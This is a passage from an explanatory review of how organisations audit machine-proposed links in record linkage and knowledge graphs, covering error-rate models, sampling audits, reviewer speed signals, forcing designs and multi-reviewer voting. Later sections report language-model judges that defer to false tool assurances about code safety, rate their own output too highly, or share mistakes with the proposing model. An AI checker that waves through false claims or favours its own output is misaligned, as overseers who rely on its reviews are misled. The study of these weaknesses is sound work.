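Step 3 gives more weight to reviewers whose answers are more informative. Suppose *p* is 0.80 and two lenient clerks, each with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.70, accept a link, while a strict clerk with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.05 rejects it. The probability of this pattern is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10 if the link is true and 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95 if it is false. Weighting these probabilities by 0.80 and 0.20 gives the link a 46% chance of being true, so the method would narrowly reject it even though two of the three clerks accepted it.

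The method needs at least three reviewers if their answers are the only source of information. Two reviewers who each say yes or no can produce four patterns of answers, which give three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: *p* and two rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to only two language-model classifiers and sets its starting values from 400 human labels.

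Dawid and Skene's model also treats all links as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which gives each item its own difficulty but assumes that people are equally likely to make both kinds of error. Neither is ideal for links, because Dawid and Skene's model can't account for the twins being harder than most pairs, and GLAD can't distinguish a lenient clerk from a strict one.

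The most serious limitation is the assumption that reviewers err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) examines this assumption for language models that judge other models' output. These judges often share training data and faults, and a method that assumes independence counts their shared mistakes as separate evidence. In one example with three judges, such a method picks the wrong answer with near certainty, even when given each judge's correct error rates.

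The same problem arises when all the human reviewers have seen the program's suggestion. If every clerk accepts every link, the best explanation under this model is that all the links are true and all the clerks are perfect. Clerks who accepted every link without checking would give the same answers, so some seeded items or independently checked links are still necessary.

### Sampling decisions, including the discarded pairs

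An audit can instead re-examine a sample of past decisions, with better evidence than the clerk had and without showing the auditor what the clerk decided. *Stratified sampling* divides the decisions into groups, samples each group separately and scales the results up. Suppose the hospitals audit the clerk's 1,000 decisions along with the 5,000 pairs that the program scored and discarded:

| Group | Pairs | Re-examined | Wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
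|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the clerk | 820 | 100 | 7 | 57 |
| Rejected by the clerk | 180 | 100 | 22 | 40 |
| Discarded by the program | 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 50 |

The first two rows imply that *a* is about 0.95 and *b* about 0.29. The scaling matters because the groups differ so much in size. The auditor found 34 mistakes in 700 pairs, or 4.9%, but the estimated rate for all 6,000 pairs is 2.5%. The estimates are still rough, since finding 7 mistakes among 100 accepted pairs is compatible with about 28 to 113 false links in the whole group.

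*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports an audit of the records excluded from a literature review. A second reader re-examined 122 of the 591 excluded records, taking at least two from each of 41 categories of exclusion. Seven of the 122 (5.7%) belonged in the review. The sample over-represented small categories, and weighting for this lowered the estimated rate of wrong exclusions to 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. That implies about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 records nobody re-read.

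The review reports a recall of 98.6%, but only for records its searches had retrieved. Blocking sets a similar limit in record linkage.

Record linkage needs finer groups because errors concentrate where the evidence is ambiguous. Lam and colleagues divide candidate pairs by match probability, by which fields agree, by how many other plausible matches a record has, and by demographic group. An organisation then chooses how precise the estimate should be in each range of match probability, and uses a single setting to scale the whole plan to its budget.

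They tested the design on 50,000 records with about 478,000 candidate pairs, for which they already knew the true matches. Reviewing about 23% of the pairs gave an error of 4.2% in the overall estimate. Reviewing about 7% roughly doubled the error, to 9.3%. Accuracy fell most in the middle range of scores, where true and false pairs mix, and stayed high for the top scores. Even the smaller review would require people to check over 30,000 pairs, so smaller organisations would have to accept rougher estimates or audit only part of the score range.

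An organisation can estimate how many true links the whole process misses, from blocking to review, by using *positive controls*, which are records it knows from another source should link. Doidge and colleagues describe a study that linked prisoners to a register of deaths. Of 311 prisoners who had died in prison, 36 did not link to a death record, which suggests a recall of about 88%. This estimate is too high if some of the 275 who did link were matched to the wrong death, and it applies to other prisoners only if their records are of similar quality.

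*Negative controls* are records that should not link, so any link is an error. Another study submitted the records of 1,046 women whose pregnancies had not led to a live birth, and 124 of them linked to a birth record. Some false links also reveal themselves later, as when one patient seems to be in two distant hospitals at once or to enter hospital after dying. Doidge and colleagues caution that most false links produce nothing so implausible. They advise against quietly deleting the implausible cases, because these show which groups of patients the errors affect.

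### Speed, streaks and reverts

All these methods take extra work, whereas a system can record behaviour for free. MMiller_WMF (2021), in *Add an image*, listed four signals that Wikipedia might use to slow down careless newcomers who review suggested images:

- *Quantity*: how many suggestions they handle in a day.
- *Reverts*: how many of their edits other editors undo.
- *Speed*: how little time they spend on each suggestion.
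- *Ratio*: whether they answer yes or no more often than the program's accuracy would predict.

The developers wanted to start with the simplest option, a limit on quantity. After answering yes or no to 25 image suggestions in a day, a newcomer would get no more until midnight. Skipped suggestions would not count. The number came from English Wikipedia, where editors had set the same limit after some participants in an image campaign made many weak edits.

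None of the four signals measures *b*, and quantity is almost no evidence of accuracy. A one-sided record is hard to interpret without knowing *p*, which is also a problem for the warning proposed for "Add a link". The hospital's clerk has a 0.7% chance of accepting 25 proposals in a row at *p* = 0.80, but a 12% chance at *p* = 0.95. A warning that was useful when the program was mediocre would therefore give frequent false alarms once the program improved.

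When most reviewers are careful, even a good signal can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 reviewers rubber-stamp, and a speed check flags 80% of them and 10% of the careful ones. It flags 17 reviewers, 9 of whom are careful. A flag is therefore a sensible reason to give a reviewer more seeded items, but a poor reason to penalise them.

Wikipedia's developers never built the more sophisticated limits. In their data, even the busiest newcomers averaged fewer than ten image edits a day, compared with about 100 for some users of "Add a link", and other editors reverted relatively few of the images. The staff member who closed the proposal thought the limits would be complex to build and might reassure patrollers more as "security theater" than by having a measurable benefit. Communities could already lower the daily limit.

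An editor of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia reports cutting the daily maximum for suggested edits from 25 to 10 (KStoller-WMF, 2025, *Design Exploration*). The concern was that a newcomer could make 500 easy edits in 20 days and soon qualify to vote in the community's decisions, whether or not the links were good.

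## Changes to the review that have been tested

A daily limit reduces the number of links a careless reviewer can approve, but it does not make reviewers better at judging them. To improve the judgements, researchers have changed when reviewers see the machine's answer, what evidence appears beside it, and how many people or models judge each link.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Having reviewers form an opinion before they see the machine's answer gives them something to compare it with. Researchers call this design, and others that interrupt quick acceptance, *cognitive forcing functions*. The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right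 ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

In some designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. In the three forcing designs, they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Result | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
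| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall performance did not change, because people also made less use of good suggestions. The table implies that when the AI was right, about 72% of participants who saw its suggestion at once removed the right ingredient, compared with 67% in the forcing designs.

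If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points on wrong suggestions and lowers it by 5 on right ones, it would raise total accuracy only when fewer than about 79% of suggestions are right. This figure is rough, but it suggests that forcing could add errors when 95% of the proposed links are true. A hospital that fears merged records more than split ones might still want forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a delay or a button.

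Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome for users. The average differences in trust and willingness to use the system again were small and not significant. However, participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that lets users choose their favourite review screen may get less accurate reviews. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 patient pairs would also add more than eight hours to the work.

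Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy such thinking less. Delayed advice also led people to disregard correct answers in the face-matching experiment, so judging first is a useful option for some queues but a poor general rule.

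Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) reversed the usual roles in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*. They collected 2,507 comparisons between AI and other scientific methods from 268 papers. People found and recorded every comparison. GPT-4 then searched each paper for comparisons, checked the recorded numbers against the text and reported whether its reading matched the record. A person settled every disagreement.

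The process was meant to reduce errors while avoiding automation bias, and the first people to read the papers had no machine answer to rely on. But nobody would notice an error that a person and GPT-4 both made, and the process saves no reading time. Measuring how many errors it prevents by having people answer first would require an experiment that compared this order with one where GPT-4 answers first.

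A hospital could not get the same benefit by comparing a clerk's blind answers with the linkage program's, because the program proposed every pair in the queue. The two would disagree only on the clerk's 180 rejections. Reviewing those again could recover the 40 true links among them, but it would not catch any of the 60 false links the clerk accepted. Catching those requires a second opinion from a person or model that can also reject pairs.

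### Explanations and evidence on the screen

Many systems show reviewers why the machine made a suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect of such explanations, and in Benk and Miller's experiment the group shown an explanation moved furthest towards saying yes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that the effect of an explanation depends on effort. A person can solve the task alone, use the explanation to check the answer, or accept the answer unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or a correct answer is worth enough to them.

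In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking a written argument for an answer to a reading-comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions in easy mazes, but they reduced this over-reliance in hard mazes, which took far more work to solve alone. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more. Larger payments for accuracy also reduced over-reliance, although the small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had not.

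On this account, quoting the source passage beside an extracted triple should help the reviewer, because reading two sentences takes much less effort than reading a paper. A paragraph arguing that the two Marsh records describe one woman should not help the clerk, who could compare the five fields in the time it takes to read the paragraph.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, compared showing the AI's written reasoning with highlighting the evidence in the text. Written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting had no significant effect. Participants who saw wrong suggestions in any form chose the wrong answer more often than those who saw none. When only the AI's label appeared, tutors followed 66% of wrong suggestions and members of the public recruited online followed 76%, so experience with the subject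 gave limited protection. Highlighting looks safer than written reasoning, but this experiment does not show that it helps people catch errors.

In 2020, Wikimedia's designers tested two prototypes of "Add a link" with people new to editing, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Seeing the possible reasons for rejecting a link seemed to help participants think more critically. Otherwise, they tended to judge a link by the card on the screen, mainly from its short description of the target article and from whether the linked words matched the target. Someone judging this way might accept a link to the wrong hockey association. The designers suggested making the reasons easier to see and replacing the short description with the opening of the target article.

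This was the designers' impression from recorded sessions, and they did not measure accuracy. The idea is still easy to test, since displaying the reasons adds no work for a person who rejects a link. Participants often dismissed the introductory instructions without reading them, which suggests that reminders belong on the screen where people decide.

### Several reviewers

A second or third opinion can correct one person's mistake. If three clerks judge the same false link independently and each has b = 0.30, a majority accepts it with probability

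b³ + 3b²(1 − b) = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216

or about 22%. With a = 0.95, the majority accepts 99.3% of true links. For the 1,000 patient pairs, of which 800 are true, the results depend on the voting rule:

| Rule | True links rejected | False links accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk decides | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Two of three must accept | 6 | 43 | 49 |
| All three must accept | 114 | 5 | about 120 |

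Majority voting among three clerks halves the errors, mostly by accepting true links that a single clerk would have rejected. If merging two patients' records counts as five times as bad as splitting one patient's, the weighted error totals are 340 for a single clerk, about 222 for a majority vote and about 141 when all three clerks must accept a link. Under that weighting, the hospital should require all three to accept.

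These gains depend on clerks making different mistakes. In the earlier mix, half of the false links are easy (b = 0.05) and half are convincing (b = 0.55), so each clerk accepts 30% on average. A majority vote of three clerks accepts less than 1% of the easy ones but 57% of the convincing ones, or 29% overall, so it catches hardly any more false links than one clerk does. If all three clerks make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%. More votes cannot help with the records of twins if every clerk sees the same inadequate evidence.

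Three full reviews also triple the work. It takes less work to have two clerks judge every pair and ask a third only when they disagree, as the census office did. In the independent example, the two clerks would disagree on about 160 pairs, so the hospitals would need about 2,160 judgements instead of 3,000. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, provided the third clerk does not see the first two answers.

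Qiang and colleagues point out that crowd systems typically give a non-expert's decision the same weight as an expert's. A majority of people who don't know the anatomical terms can therefore outvote the one person who does.

### Asking again about the same link

A system can use each answer immediately and ask again about the links that seem most doubtful, instead of collecting several votes on every link. Cruz, Palmonari and colleagues (2016) simulated this with ten users in *Quality-Based Model For Effective and Robust Multi-User ... Ontology Matching*. They set a *revalidation rate*, the share of questions about links that somebody has already judged. The system gave priority to links with conflicting earlier answers or rival matches, and it never asked the same user about a link twice. It considered a link settled once three answers agreed.

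In the main test, which joined two small vocabularies for bibliographic references, the program alone had an F-measure of 0.73. The table shows the total improvement in F-measure over 100 answers, on the paper's own scale, when each answer affected only its own link.

| Questions that repeat a link | No user errors | 10% errors | 15% errors | 20% errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
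| 30% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

When users are accurate, repeated questions take the place of questions about new links. When users' error rate is above about 10%, repeating 30% of the questions does better than repeating none, and at a 25% error rate it more than doubles the improvement. Repeating 50% of the questions protects the results best against user errors, but it is slower and never has the highest total in this table.

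Cruz and colleagues compared their method, which uses each answer immediately, with one that waits for five votes before changing anything. On three easier tasks, where the program's F-measure started between 0.86 and 0.93, their method improved results faster at first. But with 10% errors, those gains later shrank or disappeared, and after 100 answers the five-vote method was ahead on all three tasks. Using answers immediately therefore suits a team with time for only a few, while a team planning a long review can wait for a consensus.

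The researchers assumed that five-vote majorities were always right. If users err independently 10% of the time, such a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. At a 25% error rate it would be wrong about 10% of the time, so the comparison at that rate favours the five-vote method. The simulated users' mistakes were also unrelated, so repeating questions would help less where real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

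Repeating a question helps only if the system counts the answers together. If it keeps showing a rejected link until someone accepts it, as in the earlier hospital example, repetition lets in more false links. Chitre and colleagues proposed testing an interface that shows each link once, in a fixed order, and prevents reviewers from returning to it. This would stop reviewers from reversing correct decisions, but also from correcting wrong ones.

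### Language models as reviewers

Language models can check links at a scale that people cannot. Acharya and colleagues found that, on the climate knowledge graph, a model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Both were judging whether a given passage supported a given triple, which is a fairly definite question. Models do less well when experts disagree about the answer.

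*Selective Reception* (Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract relations from medieval commentaries on the work of the rabbi Nachmanides. Two scholars independently judged 147 of the relations and agreed only weakly (kappa 0.18). The paper then compared two model judges with the scholars on the 60 relations on which the scholars agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.04, barely better than chance. The sample is small and both models have newer successors, but a stronger model could not resolve the scholars' disagreement.

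Much of that disagreement was about what to call the relations. Whether a commentator "identifies" a divine attribute with a power or merely "associates" the two is a matter of interpretation. The scholars marked 44% of "symbolizes" relations as wrong but only 12% of "associated with" relations. A team could therefore make review more reliable by using broader relation names, but the graph would be less informative.

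Miller and colleagues used Gemini for all their reported scores, which they use to compare systems, not to measure accuracy. This limit is sensible, but scores from a judge that barely agrees with the experts are weak evidence even for ranking systems.

Models and people can also differ in how willing they are to decide. *GRACE* (2026) reports on a system that expands knowledge graphs and asks a reviewer to settle uncertain claims. A language model and a group of graduate students in language technology judged the same 29 claims:

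| Reviewer | Confirmed | Rejected | Did not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Graduate students | 11 | 17 | 1 |

The final systems answered 48 test questions equally well. The claims had no reference answers, so the students may have been better at spotting false ones or just more willing to reject them. Undecided claims stay in the queue, so this model would have left 45% of the work for someone else. That may be better than guessing if a person is available to review the remaining claims.

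Language models can also defer to other software, much as people defer to machines. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code. Each piece came with notes attributed to an analysis program. Some notes were true, and others gave either a *false assurance* that the code contained a safety check or a *false alarm* that one was missing. The models could have refuted either by reading the code.

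False assurances reduced the share of flaws that the model deepseek-chat found from 75% to 64%, compared with true notes about the same operations. Four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. Deepseek-chat even cleared safe code more often after a false alarm, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances.

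When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. So the model could usually detect a false assurance but often did not check for one. This resembles how the mammogram readers missed cancers when the AI had marked nothing. It suggests that a model reviewing a proposed link should see the source records without the proposer's assurance that they match, although Liu and Gao did not test links.

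Telling the model to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify improved accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the 7-point gain on new examples was not statistically significant. Printing the source line that contradicted the false note did not help. Asking the model to judge the code before it saw the notes improved accuracy by only about 5 points when the assurances were false.

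The most successful change was to verify each claim in a separate model call, then give a list of the refuted claims to the model that made the final judgement. In a test on 300 new pairs of code samples, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, and did not lower it when the notes were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of model calls, but this usually costs much less than doubling the number of human reviews.

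### When the proposer and the checker make the same mistakes

A model that checks its own proposals may repeat the misreadings that produced the false ones. Suppose a checker has a = 0.95 and b = 0.30 when its mistakes are independent of the proposer's. Of 200 false links, it accepts 60. If it shares the proposer's mistake on half of them, it accepts all 100 of those and 30 of the others, or 130 in total. Precision among accepted links then drops from 93% to 85%.

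Miller and colleagues chose a judge model from a different provider than the model that extracted the relations, partly because models tend to rate their own output too highly. They also found that their software could use the extracting model as its own judge without warning, and they fixed this before any of the reported runs. Any team with a separate checking step should look for the same fault in its logs.

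*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which keeps a triple only if models from two different families both judge it correct. The filter kept 6,157 triples from a textbook and removed 1,843. The counts show how strict it was, but not how many of the removed triples were false. If each model has a = 0.95 and b = 0.30 and they err independently, requiring both to accept a triple lowers b to 0.09, but also lowers a to 0.90.

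Models from different providers can still make the same mistakes, because they often learn from similar text. Miller and colleagues' two judges flagged errors at a similar overall rate but often disagreed about which relations were wrong (kappa 0.36). Such disagreements are useful because they show which links a person should check. Where the models agree, their answers still need to be tested against the judgments of people who have not seen them.

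### Who should decide which links

Most systems that divide the work do so by confidence. *Full-Stack Knowledge Graph and LLM Framework for Post-Quantum Cyber Readiness* (2026) describes a program that maps the connections between an organisation's computer systems. The program sends a connection to the security team when a language model's confidence falls below 0.7 for private-network and cloud connections, or below 0.5 for most others. *From Static Bibliometrics to Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proposes sending experts links that are novel or have important consequences, as well as those with low confidence. These designs are reasonable, but relying on a confidence threshold requires evidence that confidence matches accuracy.

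Automatic acceptance is easiest to justify when a group of links has a precision above the reviewer's break-even, which is about 0.93 for the hospital's clerk. To be 95% confident that the group meets this level, an auditor would have to check at least 44 randomly chosen links against good evidence and find no errors. If a false link does five times as much harm as a missing one, the break-even rises to 0.986 and the required sample to about 210. The census office's strict rules, which also required that a pair have no rival match, are a good model for this group.

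Some accepted links will still be wrong despite high confidence, such as those that merge the records of twins, so the hospitals should keep auditing a random sample after the system goes live. They should also sample each type of link separately, because a program with 98% precision overall could be right only 80% of the time on newborns, and an overall sample of 44 might contain few newborns or none.

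Ordinary reviewers are most useful for doubtful links that the available evidence can settle. Clerks reviewed links of this kind in the census. This use of reviewers is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of people and machines did best when the people were better at the task than the machine. A language model can do some of this work if blind tests show that its a and b are at least as good as the clerks' on the same kind of link.

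Specialists cost more than clerks, so it makes sense to reserve them for disputes. Suppose two clerks review the 1,000 patient pairs independently, and a specialist with a = 0.99 and b = 0.10 decides the 160 on which they disagree. About 29 errors remain, compared with 49 if a third clerk decides. A specialist who judged all 1,000 pairs would make 28. The hospitals would get nearly the same accuracy from 160 specialist judgements as from 1,000, though they would also pay for 2,000 clerk judgements.

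The advantage shrinks when clerks tend to make the same mistakes, because a specialist who sees only disputes never sees the false links that both clerks accepted. If half of the false links are easy to spot and half are convincing, as in the voting example, about 39 errors remain, including 30 false links that no specialist reviewed. Links with serious consequences should therefore go to a specialist even when the clerks agree. The passport study supports using specialists where false matches are the main danger, because the facial examiners' advantage came from making fewer false matches.

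A specialist cannot supply missing evidence. If two newborn records contain only the name John Doe and a date, the hospitals need another identifier or a way to leave the pair undecided. Where specialists disagree as often as the Nachmanides scholars did, storing both readings is more accurate than choosing one by vote.

*From Static Bibliometrics to Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* also proposes recording which checks each accepted link passed and whether a program or an expert made the final decision. With that record, the hospitals could measure each route's error rate and move a type of link from one route to another when those rates change.
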